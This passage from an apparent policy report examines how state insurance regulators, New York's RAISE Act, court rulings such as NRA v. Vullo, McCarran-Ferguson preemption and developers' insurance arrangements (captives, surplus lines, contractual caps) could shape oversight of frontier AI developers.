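In May 2026, DFS also sent letters to the companies it already regulates, warning them about the cyber risk from frontier models. The letters created no new duties and did not apply to AI developers. A bank or insurer that ignored the warning could still violate the existing cybersecurity regulation, which requires companies to update their risk assessments when technology materially changes the risks they face.

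The department returned to the subject in September, when a senior New York regulator said the launch of a powerful new model could call for an updated assessment, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. An insurer that follows this advice will ask whether a new model makes its own computers easier to attack. The same staff could also ask whether the model makes its customers easier to attack, or how safely the developers it covers test their models, but the insurer doesn't have to do either to protect its own systems.

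### New York compared with California and Illinois

Other states have passed or proposed duties similar to those in New York's act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

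New York's choice of agency is more unusual. In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which prepares the state for disasters and does not supervise insurers. They have 15 days to report, compared with 72 hours in New York. Unlike New York's law, California's protects whistleblowers, but it does not require developers to disclose their ownership or pay for the cost of oversight. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls parts of the New York act a "marked departure" from California's.

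Illinois has gone further on verification. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits could help insurers more than anything New York now requires, if developers agreed to share them. New York's office might also use its rulemaking power to ask for a copy of any audit a developer had already paid for.

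All three states let developers meet some of their duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) suggests that this could make courts less likely to find that a future federal law displaces the state laws. In New York the option covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to register and publish its framework.

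### Two kinds of authority in one department

DFS will supervise AI developers under one law and insurers under others. Its authority over one group does not carry over to the other.

| | DIGIT, under the RAISE Act | DFS, under New York's insurance laws |
|---|---|---|
| Supervises | Frontier developers, especially large ones | Insurers, agents and brokers licensed in New York |
| Can ask for | Disclosure statements, incident reports, risk summaries and further reports required by rule | Answers to written questions, financial records, policy forms and rates |
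| Can refuse | No express power to refuse a model or framework | Licenses, and many policy forms and rates |
| Can penalize directly | Missing or false disclosure statements | Violations of insurance law |

DIGIT therefore cannot order a developer to buy insurance, and DFS's insurance staff cannot order an insurer's customer to change how it tests models. The department could still link its oversight of insurance and AI by having DIGIT ask large developers, through the disclosure statement or a reporting rule, how much liability cover they have, which AI losses their policies exclude and what safety conditions their insurers have set. An insurer's refusal to cover a certain activity, or its demand for better containment, would be relevant to an office that studies catastrophic risk, though a developer might object that its insurance has little to do with safety.

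### Whether information could pass between them

The act probably allows DFS's insurance staff to see incident reports. DIGIT is part of the department and reports to the same superintendent as the insurance staff. DIGIT can send incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, so it would be odd if the act barred colleagues in the same department from seeing them.

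The rules are tighter for the three-month reports on internal use. DIGIT must take reasonable precautions to limit access to "personnel authorized to know the information". The act does not specify who can authorize them or require them to work for DIGIT. The superintendent could perhaps authorize an insurance examiner with a specific reason to read a report, but giving the whole insurance staff access would be hard to reconcile with that language.

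If a developer reported that it had lost control of a model and that someone was injured, DFS could ask the insurers it supervises how many of their customers use the model and what their policies would pay. Asking about only that model could reveal the incident, so DFS would have to word the question carefully, perhaps by asking about several models at once. DFS could not rely on the act's sharing provision to give the report to an insurer, because that provision covers only government bodies.

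Information could also pass from insurance examiners to DIGIT. If an examiner found an engineer's warning about poor containment in an insurer's file on a developer, DIGIT could compare the warning with the developer's published framework. The confidentiality rules that protect insurance examinations might limit how DIGIT used the file, particularly in a public case. A developer that expected its insurer's notes to reach DIGIT might also tell the insurer less, or buy its policy from a company that DFS does not examine.

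Insurers will learn much less from DIGIT than DFS will. Incident reports will be exempt from New York's public records law, but from 2028 DIGIT will publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregate information about them. Underwriters could use it to see whether serious incidents are becoming more common, but not to set lower premiums for more careful developers. When there are only a few developers, aggregate figures do little to hide their identities, so DIGIT may have to omit details that insurers would find useful.

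The internal-use summaries are less clearly protected because of what looks like a drafting mistake. The public records exemption refers to reports made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably follow the legislature's evident intention, but it would be safer for the legislature to correct the section number.

DIGIT could also share reports with insurance commissioners in other states, since they are government officials. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, and argues that New York could do this without new legislation. The reports could help Connecticut's commissioner decide what to ask Travelers in a stress test. But New York exempts the reports only from its own public records law, so before accepting one, Connecticut would have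 to make sure that its own law let it keep the report confidential.

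## Legal limits: statutory authority, free speech and federal preemption

New York's insurance regulator will supervise AI developers because the legislature passed an AI law. A commissioner in another state would have to rely on insurance law and could be sued. An insurer might argue that the insurance code doesn't authorize the commissioner's demand. A developer might argue that the state was punishing it for its opinions, and the Justice Department might argue that federal law overrides state law.

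### Rules aimed at an insurer's customer

Commissioners have only the powers that legislatures give them. In *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, quoted a state statute directing DFS to ensure the solvency, safety and soundness of banks and insurers. A court would ask whether a rule served such a purpose and what evidence the commissioner had for the rule.

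Commissioners have some room to interpret their powers. After wildfires, many California homeowners discovered that they were underinsured, and the state's commissioner issued a rule on how insurers estimate the cost of rebuilding a home. The commissioner treated an incomplete estimate as a misleading statement, which the insurance code already prohibited. The California Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2017.

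A court is less likely to uphold an agency rule that settles a broad public controversy. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. The council had authority over public health, but it had weighed health against business interests on its own, after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on a law. An insurer could make a similar argument against DFS. The RAISE Act gives the department no express power to refuse a model, so a rule that achieved the same result through insurance could look like a way around the legislature.

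Suppose a commissioner requires an independent assessment of a developer's containment whenever an insurer risks more than 5 percent of its capital on that developer. The commissioner could defend this rule as protecting the insurer's ability to pay claims, without mentioning public safety. For a specialist insurer with $200 million in capital, a $25 million policy is 12.5 percent of that capital, so a claim could affect its ability to pay other customers. For an insurer with $20 billion, the same policy is about 0.1 percent, and the rule would not apply.

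If a commissioner forbade all insurers to cover developers whose models lack a kill switch, a court would probably conclude that the commissioner was regulating AI companies. A $25 million claim could not endanger a large insurer, and the developer would lose its coverage without gaining any protection. An insurance rule may also benefit the public, as California's wildfire discounts do by protecting neighbors, but it needs an insurance reason strong enough to justify it alone.

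Some state courts defer to a commissioner's reading of an unclear statute, but Florida, Arizona and Wisconsin have largely ended that practice. States also generally require public notice and comment before an agency adopts a general rule. A commissioner who attached the same safety condition to every AI exclusion could lose in court for skipping that process, even if the insurance code allowed the condition.

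An insurer that depends on the commissioner for its license may prefer to comply with a legally doubtful demand. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the insurers settled with New York's superintendent, and the NRA, which had lost its insurance, sued.

### What New York's superintendent allegedly told insurers

In October 2017, DFS began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance program endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun rights group. The broker Lockton administered it, and Chubb and Lloyd's underwrote it. According to the Second Circuit, the program covered New Yorkers even for intentional or criminally negligent shootings, and the NRA promoted it without an insurance license. The NRA later conceded that the programs DFS investigated were illegal.

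On February 14, 2018, a gunman killed 17 students and staff at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Later that month, according to the NRA's complaint, superintendent Maria Vullo met privately with executives of Lloyd's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* reproduces the Supreme Court's account of the meeting. Vullo raised technical violations unrelated to the NRA and allegedly said she would be "less interested" in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also allegedly offered to focus on syndicates that did business with the NRA and ignore others that sold similar policies. Lloyd's agreed to scale back its NRA business.

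Lockton's chairman called the NRA on February 25 and said privately that the firm was cutting ties to avoid losing its New York license, according to the complaint as summarized in Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law-Second Amendment-Right to Bear Arms-Blacklisting of NRA*. The NRA's corporate insurer then refused to renew its coverage at any price.

On April 19, Vullo sent guidance letters to insurers and banks encouraging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA and similar groups. In a press release the same day, she urged them to join the companies that had already cut ties. In May, Lockton settled with DFS for $7 million and Chubb for $1.3 million, and Lloyd's settled in December for $5 million. Lockton and Chubb also agreed not to provide any NRA-endorsed insurance programs, even lawful ones, though they could still sell the NRA insurance for its own operations.

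### What the courts decided

The NRA sued in May 2018. Six years later the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had stated a valid First Amendment claim. The case had not gone to trial, so the Court had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true.

Justice Sotomayor's opinion relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a state commission had pressured a distributor to stop selling books the commission considered harmful to the young. That precedent bars officials from using threats against one private party to suppress another's speech. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court considered Vullo's power over insurers, her alleged words to Lloyd's and how Lloyd's responded. It reasoned that an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as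 a threat to prosecute them.

The illegality of Carry Guard was no defense. Vullo could enforce insurance law, but not to punish the NRA's advocacy. The Court also warned that officials can use intermediaries to reach organizations they do not directly control. An insurer has less at stake in its customer's message than the customer does, so it is more likely to give in to pressure. A commissioner who used insurers to influence AI developers would be relying on that tendency.

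The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Second Circuit, which granted Vullo qualified immunity on July 17, 2025. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless the law was clear when they acted. Earlier cases had mostly involved pressure on speakers, or on businesses that carried their speech, such as a book distributor or a billboard company. The judges found that it had been unclear in 2018 whether the same rule covered pressure on insurers over their underwriting.

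The NRA (2025) petitioned the Supreme Court again, arguing that the justices had said their 2024 decision broke no new ground, so Vullo should have known the rule. That is a strong objection, but the Court declined the case on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. No court decided whether Vullo had done what the NRA alleged. A commissioner who did today what the NRA alleged would find it much harder to claim qualified immunity, because the 2024 ruling now covers insurers. Qualified immunity also does not prevent a court from ordering an official to stop.

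### What a commissioner could still do about AI developers

The First Amendment protects AI companies' lobbying, published research and criticism of regulators. Testing a model in a poorly isolated environment is conduct rather than speech, and *Vullo* does not prevent a regulator from asking insurers about it.

| What the commissioner does | Likely result under *Vullo* |
|---|---|
| Tells insurers to drop a developer because it lobbied against an AI bill | Unconstitutional |
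| Offers to overlook an insurer's violations if it drops a developer that criticized the department | Unconstitutional |
| Publicly criticizes a developer's safety record without threatening anyone | Allowed |
| Requires insurers to assess every developer's containment in the same way | Allowed, if the insurance code authorizes it |
| Orders an inspection of one developer shortly after it criticized the commissioner | Depends on the reason for the inspection |
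| Presses insurers to exclude models that give certain political answers | Probably unconstitutional if a court treats the answers as protected speech |

Courts have not clearly settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. A commissioner could mostly avoid the question by focusing on issues like model theft and containment rather than the opinions in that output.

A developer could also claim retaliation if it opposed a state AI bill in March and the commissioner asked its insurer to demand an inspection in April. According to the Second Circuit, the commissioner could answer by showing that the department would have acted anyway. A written policy that applied to every developer and was adopted before the dispute would be good evidence of that, while a private phone call to the insurer would be much harder to defend.

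*Vullo* concerns speech, so it would not necessarily stop a commissioner from offering an insurer leniency on old violations in return for safer testing by its customer. But the insurance code probably does not authorize this bargain, and a court that learned of it would have reason to doubt the commissioner's other explanations.

### How McCarran-Ferguson protects state insurance law

A state law normally gives way when it conflicts with an act of Congress. McCarran-Ferguson makes an exception for state insurance laws. In *Humana v. Forsyth* (1999), the Supreme Court applied this exception by asking whether:

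- the federal statute specifically relates to the business of insurance
- the state enacted its law to regulate the business of insurance
- the federal statute would invalidate, impair or supersede the state law

The McCarran-Ferguson Act blocks a federal statute only if that statute does not specifically relate to insurance, the state law was enacted to regulate insurance, and applying the federal statute would invalidate, impair or supersede the state law. In *Humana Inc. v. Forsyth*, policyholders sued a health insurer under a federal racketeering law, accusing it of hiding the discounts it received from a hospital. The Supreme Court let them proceed because the racketeering law did not conflict with Nevada's insurance rules or interfere with how the state enforced them.

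A state defending an AI safety rule under McCarran-Ferguson would have the most trouble showing that the rule regulates insurance. In *SEC v. National Securities* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state law protecting an insurer's shareholders did not regulate insurance, because the business of insurance centers on the relationship between insurer and policyholder. In *Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993), the Court considered an Ohio law on who gets paid first when an insurer fails. It held that McCarran-Ferguson protected the law's priority for policyholders over the federal government, but not the same priority for ordinary creditors.

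An AI stress test fits these cases well because it helps an insurer pay its policyholders. A rule meant to protect the public from an insured developer looks more like the shareholder law. A rule with a weak insurance purpose may therefore exceed the commissioner's authority under the state's insurance code and also lose its protection from federal preemption.

Congress can remove the protection by addressing insurance directly. A 1916 statute let national banks in small towns sell insurance, while Florida prohibited many banks from doing so. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Court held that the federal statute specifically related to insurance and overrode Florida's law. Congress could likewise override state law with a sentence barring states from regulating insurance for AI developers.

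State insurance rules must also comply with the Constitution. McCarran-Ferguson gives states a strong defense against the claim that an insurance rule burdens interstate commerce, but in 1985 the Supreme Court found that an Alabama tax favoring local insurers violated equal protection. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies. It held that the law interfered with the president's foreign policy and that McCarran-Ferguson did not protect it. The ruling could matter if a safety condition required a developer to show technical details to a Lloyd's syndicate in London while federal officials were restricting exports of the same model.

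### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and directs officials to recommend a federal law preempting many of them. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the proposed exceptions cover child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and other topics that officials may choose later. Insurance is not on the list, though officials could add it.

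An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the immediate threat to states is litigation. Hilton (2025) reports in *Legislators ‘greatly disturbed’ by Trump order hijacking oversight of AI* that the law firm Gibson Dunn expected suits based on federal preemption or interstate commerce to fail. The commerce argument would be even weaker against an insurance rule.

The attorney general announced the task force in a January memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the department joined a suit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI. The department based its claim on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, and McCarran-Ferguson is no defense to such a claim. A rule requiring insurers to examine every developer's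 containment would be much less open to an equal protection challenge.

Colorado has since repealed the law, but a federal proposal against state AI rules still focused on it in July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). Neither case concerns insurance or the RAISE Act.

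### The NAIC's objections

The NAIC expressed "deep concern" about the order in its *Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2025). According to Hilton, the NAIC warned that the order could affect analytical tools insurers use every day and stop regulators from dealing with risks in pricing, underwriting and claims, even where no real AI was involved. NCOIL, the state legislators' group, predicted in a statement that the administration would hear from the courts about this "questionable Order".

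Congress had already rejected a broader restriction. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, and House leaders dropped another attempt from a defense bill that December, according to *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means for Insurers*. In Route Fifty's *Stopping federal moratorium empowers states to continue robust, tailored AI oversight* (2025), four NAIC officers acknowledged that the ten-year moratorium did not specifically target insurance, but they still expected it to override state regulators' authority.

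McCarran-Ferguson might have spared state insurance laws from the proposed federal ban on state AI rules, but the NAIC was right not to count on it. A court could have read such an explicit ban as covering insurers too, and the NAIC complained in a letter that earlier drafts had defined AI very broadly. Insurers and regulators might have spent years in court finding out which pricing models the ban covered.

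The NAIC's March 2026 position paper argues that insurers have the same legal obligations whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes a decision. That argument would support a commissioner who examined an insurer's claims software much more than it would support one who wanted to change how OpenAI tests a new model.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that is the most developed proposal in Congress for a federal law on frontier AI. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still apply general laws and regulate how companies offer and use AI. People could still bring common-law claims such as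 negligence, so developers would still have a reason to buy liability insurance.

The clause would probably most affect the RAISE Act and similar laws in California and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would replace many of their requirements with federal ones, but it would not replace New York's system for registering developers and their owners. Insurance does not appear in either account of the exceptions.

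A rule for insurers might survive federal preemption without an exception. An AI stress test regulates insurance companies, and a conditional exclusion for businesses that use AI mostly concerns deployment. A ban on insuring a developer that trains models without outside inspection would be more vulnerable, because the developer could argue that it actually regulates model development. A commissioner could reduce that risk by writing the rule to cover every large, concentrated exposure, including chemical plants, not just AI.

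If the rule still fell within the clause, the state could invoke McCarran-Ferguson, arguing that the federal act did not specifically relate to insurance and that the state rule protected policyholders. Congress could settle the matter either way by mentioning insurance in the final text.

The Future of Privacy Forum describes the preemption clause as far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the clause "sweeping" and considers the draft harmful overall as written, though he thinks it contains the best federal safety framework anyone has proposed. The two descriptions are compatible because the clause would leave most state AI laws in place but suspend much of what states have done about the most dangerous models.

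Congress has not enacted the draft. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but had no quick way to pass a law. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act before the midterms. The new Congress, which convenes in January under Democratic control, would have to take up the proposal again.

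### An insurance rule compared with the RAISE Act

The McCarran-Ferguson Act protects state laws from federal preemption if they regulate the business of insurance. The RAISE Act regulates AI developers, and having an insurance regulator administer it is not enough to qualify it for that protection.

| Federal challenge | State rule for insurers that cover AI developers | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
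| Executive order with no federal statute behind it | Stays in force | Stays in force |
| Lawsuit over a burden on interstate commerce | McCarran-Ferguson gives the state a strong defense | The state has no such defense |
| Lawsuit over equal protection or free speech | McCarran-Ferguson does not help | McCarran-Ferguson does not help |
| Great American AI Act as drafted | Probably survives if it protects solvency or policyholders | Much of it probably suspended for three years |
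| Federal law against state insurance rules on AI | Overridden | Unaffected unless the law also covers developers |

The insurance rule is less vulnerable than the RAISE Act to a lawsuit over interstate commerce and to preemption by the Great American AI Act as drafted, but it would reach only developers that buy insurance from companies the state can regulate. A state that wants to keep some authority if a new federal law passes would have a reason to adopt both.

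### Federal access to models before release

A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which certain developers share models with the federal government before release, so that it can assess national security and cybersecurity risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

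The framework does not appear to give states a formal role. It leaves their existing powers intact, because an executive order that asks for voluntary cooperation does not displace state law. New York's AI office could ask developers whether they had taken part in the federal testing, and a commissioner could ask an insurer whether it had considered the results. But a developer might not have permission to share what the testers found.

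An insurer would also learn only part of what it needs to know from a federal test that found no problems. Government testers may find that a model cannot help build a weapon, but the insurer needs to know whether the model will give bad advice to thousands of customers. The tests could still help state regulators if federal officials published even a short summary of what they examined and when, because an insurer could then ask whether the developer had changed the model since.

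## How AI developers are insured and how they can avoid state-supervised cover

Even a legally sound insurance rule may have no effect on a developer that buys no cover from a state-supervised insurer. Frontier developers disclose little about their insurance, but the available information suggests that they can buy only a fraction of the cover they might need, and that they are considering ways to pay for losses that would leave a state insurance commissioner with little to review.

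### What the developers have bought

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had $300 million of insurance, according to a Reuters summary by Dey (2025). One of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was significantly lower, and all of them agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in pending lawsuits. OpenAI used the broker Aon, whose head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, said insurers lacked "enough capacity for (model) providers". OpenAI may have bought more insurance since the report.

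Large companies usually buy this much cover from several insurers. At the limits specialist AI insurers offer, OpenAI would need at least six of them, and each would probably have too little at stake to study the company closely.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic is paying its whole $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself. CSIS writes that it is. Dey reported only that Anthropic was partly using its own funds for potential settlements, and EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) calls its exact share unclear. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay, so insurers may have contributed. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both explored using investors' money for further settlements, and that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive insurer.

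When Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026, it warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, though it is consistent with what Kalinich said about capacity.

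Both companies have also advertised for someone to run their insurance. Anthropic's undated job posting, *Head of Insurance & Business Risk*, is for someone who will decide when to insure, self-insure, use captives or shift risk by contract, and who can explain when not to buy a policy. The job in OpenAI's posting, *Head of Insurance and Risk Management*, includes leading the company's evaluation of captives. A longer copy of that posting, Glynn Capital's *Head of Insurance and Risk Management*, mentions studying whether a captive is feasible and where to base it. The postings don't show that either company has set up a captive.

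### Surplus lines and the home state

Surplus lines insurers are exempt from most review of their rates and forms. Under the federal Nonadmitted and Reinsurance Reform Act of 2010, only the customer's home state can regulate and tax a surplus lines sale. For a company, that is usually the state where it has its headquarters. Before the act, a company with offices in twenty states could face twenty sets of surplus lines rules and taxes for one policy.

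OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California can set terms for the surplus lines cover they buy. New York's Department of Financial Services will supervise both companies under the RAISE Act, but it cannot set those terms.

A broker normally has to look for an admitted insurer before using the surplus lines market. The 2010 act waives that search for large buyers. The buyer must have a qualified risk manager, pay more than $100,000 a year in commercial property and casualty premiums, and meet one of several size tests, such as having more than 500 employees. A large frontier developer would easily qualify. The broker then need only warn the buyer that an admitted policy might offer more protection, and the buyer must request the surplus lines policy in writing.

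California still licenses the broker, taxes the premium at 3 percent and requires the broker to file a record of the sale. The commissioner could use these filings to find out who insures the San Francisco developers and which AI losses their policies exclude.

California's legislature could go further and forbid brokers to sell developers policies that lack certain safety conditions. The 2010 act might allow this, because it leaves the rules to the home state. But California could not stop brokers from using a foreign insurer on the NAIC's approved list, and a developer that disliked the conditions could avoid brokers.

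### Captives

A captive would give a developer more control. Vermont requires as little as $250,000 in capital for a captive that insures only its owner, and it caps the captive's premium tax at $200,000 a year. The state's regulators can demand more capital for a riskier business plan, but they generally do not review the captive's prices or policy wording, because the policyholder owns the insurer and does not need protection from it.

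A state could in theory make containment tests a condition of licensing a developer's captive insurer. But the developer could then license the captive elsewhere, and the state would lose the fees and jobs. Captive regulators are therefore unlikely to lead on AI safety.

A captive doesn't weaken a developer's incentive to avoid losses in the way an outside policy can. If OpenAI put $300 million into a captive and the captive paid a $200 million claim, OpenAI's shareholders would bear the loss. However, a captive doesn't add anyone to check the developer's work.

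Outsiders can still become involved. The captive may buy reinsurance for its largest losses, and the reinsurer can ask questions before agreeing to cover them. A customer may also insist on a policy from a licensed insurer. The developer can then pay one to issue the policy and pass the risk on to the captive, an arrangement insurers call fronting.

A fronting policy from an admitted insurer puts the cover back under the state's rules on rates and forms, so a commissioner could apply a condition on AI exclusions. But the fronting insurer usually demands collateral, such as a letter of credit from a bank. If the collateral covers the full amount, the insurer has little reason to inspect the developer's models.

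Data centers give AI companies another reason to become familiar with captives. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that data centers are increasing the use of captives for physical risks. A company that already has a captive for its buildings could later add liability cover if the captive's regulator approves.

### Buying abroad or going without

A developer can also negotiate directly with an insurer in London or Bermuda. The foreign regulator checks the insurer's finances, and California can tax the premium but has little authority over an insurer that does no business there. The federal government generally charges a 4 percent excise tax on liability premiums paid to foreign insurers, although some tax treaties waive it. On a $15 million premium, the two taxes would come to about $1.05 million, which is a small price for avoiding a safety condition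 that might delay a new model.

A developer can also pay for its own losses without an insurer. Insurance regulators do not supervise that choice, except for a few compulsory kinds of cover. Employers, for example, generally need a state's permission to self-insure their workers' compensation. A publicly traded company must tell investors about major lawsuits and other material risks, but securities regulators do not check how it tests its models.

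Whether a developer can afford this depends on its finances, which have changed quickly. Trout estimated in 2025 which companies a $20 billion liability would bankrupt, but his figures predate Anthropic's stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $80.7 billion for those six months, which Mowshowitz attributes to an accounting effect of its rising share price rather than to spending.

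A $20 billion judgment would take about 15 percent of that $131 billion. Anthropic then went public in November with a base offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), although existing investors sold some of the shares and kept the proceeds. Anthropic now has enough cash to pay a claim equal to the maximum commercial liability cover that Trout thinks any company can buy.

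Mowshowitz, however, estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. The company expects to pay for much of it from future sales, which a disaster could reduce at the same time as it led to lawsuits.

Injured people could then have to compete with the company's suppliers for payment. In a bankruptcy, both would normally be unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after secured lenders have taken their collateral. If a developer had $60 billion left for these creditors and owed $180 billion to suppliers and $20 billion to victims, both groups would get 30 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive $6 billion. A liability insurer could pay the victims from separate money, but that would mainly benefit them, not the company buying the policy.

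Rich companies still buy insurance, and Trout explains that they often do so for the insurer's help with preventing losses and handling claims. A developer that buys insurance for those services can decline a policy with unwelcome conditions.

### How contracts move the risk

Developers also reduce their need for insurance by making customers bear more of the losses. OpenAI, for example, caps its liability at a year's fees. Suppose an accounting firm pays $200,000 a year for a model, and an agent built on it makes errors that cost the firm $5 million. Even if the model was entirely at fault, the firm could recover only 4 percent of its loss from the developer. The firm and its insurer would bear the other $4.8 million.

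An insurer that pays a claim can usually sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation). But it takes over only the rights its customer had, so the accounting firm's insurer could also recover no more than $200,000. This gives deployers' insurers another reason to exclude AI, because they would pay for a developer's mistakes without being able to recover the full amount from the developer. CSIS notes that deployers in turn pass some of the risk to consumers.

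The cap doesn't bind people outside the contract, so a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot could still sue the developer of the model that controlled it. The developer's contract might require the robot company to reimburse the developer, in which case that company or its insurer would pay. California's highest court also ruled in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury, although businesses can still agree to a cap for an ordinary breach of contract.

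Some contracts shift risk to the developer. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. AI developers commonly promise business customers that they will pay for copyright claims over a model's output. If Anthropic's indemnities follow that pattern, the company keeps the copyright risk and passes on much of the cost of its models' mistakes. Its insurers would then have more reason to examine the sources of its training data than the behavior of its agents.

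### Who demands proof of cover

The law generally does not require frontier AI developers to carry insurance, as it does many small building contractors. Many states and cities require contractors to have insurance for a license or permit, and clients ask for proof of it before letting them onto the site. An insurer can therefore threaten to put a contractor out of business by canceling the policy.

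A developer's business partners require it to carry insurance even if the law does not. CSIS calls it "utterly routine" for business customers to refuse suppliers that cannot prove they have the right cover. Different partners usually require different policies.

| Who asks | What they usually want | Why they want it |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | General liability, technology errors and omissions, and cyber, often for a few million dollars each | The supplier's mistakes or a data breach could harm them |
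| Landlords | General liability and property | Someone could be hurt or damage the building |
| Lenders and equipment lessors | Property | Fire or theft could destroy the chips or buildings that secure the loan |
| Directors and officers | Directors and officers cover | Shareholders could sue them personally |

Landlords and lenders mostly use their influence to protect buildings and equipment. An insurer that covers a data center will ask about sprinklers and backup power, but has no reason to ask whether a model can escape its test environment.

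Suppliers of computing power have much more to lose if a developer fails. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites a SpaceX filing showing an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. A $300 million liability policy equals about a week of those payments, and the money would go to people who had sued Anthropic, not to SpaceX. A deposit or a right to cancel would protect such a supplier better.

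Insurance is most likely to influence developers through their business customers, because those customers' losses can depend on how a model behaves. But they usually accept a certificate, a one-page summary that lists the supplier's policies and limits and often omits the exclusions. A developer could therefore satisfy them with a policy that excludes generative AI. A surplus lines policy will often satisfy them too, if the insurer has a good credit rating.

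The amounts also give the insurer little bargaining power. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. That is about $183 million a day, so the company takes in the full value of a $10 million policy in about 80 minutes.

Directors may be in a stronger position than customers to insist on insurance. Few people will join the board of a large public company without cover against personal lawsuits, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus mentions rising costs for this cover. An insurer could ask each year how the board supervises containment and model security, since shareholders might sue after an accident. But Anthropic could use a captive instead, because it is a Delaware corporation and Delaware has let companies insure their directors this way since 2022.

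Large customers, such as a hospital chain or a state government, could require more than a certificate from their AI supplier, for example $500 million of liability cover with no AI exclusion. A state could do so through its own purchasing rules, without involving its insurance commissioner. The developer might be unable to find such a policy, but a rich one could offer to pay the customer's losses itself, up to the same amount. The customer would be protected, and might well prefer the developer's promise to an insurer's, but no insurer would inspect the developer.

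## Losses too large to insure: mandates, pools and government backstops

A rich developer can promise to pay its customers' losses itself, but a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. Proposals for such losses usually combine compulsory insurance, a pool that developers pay into, and government money. Some would give insurance commissioners a role, while others would bypass them.

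### What makes a risk insurable

The economist Baruch Berliner published the standard tests of insurability in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, applied nine of them to generative AI.

| Test | What an insurer wants | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic validation, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
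| Largest possible loss | The insurer could survive it | Faulty code, or a failure in health care or finance, could do enormous damage |
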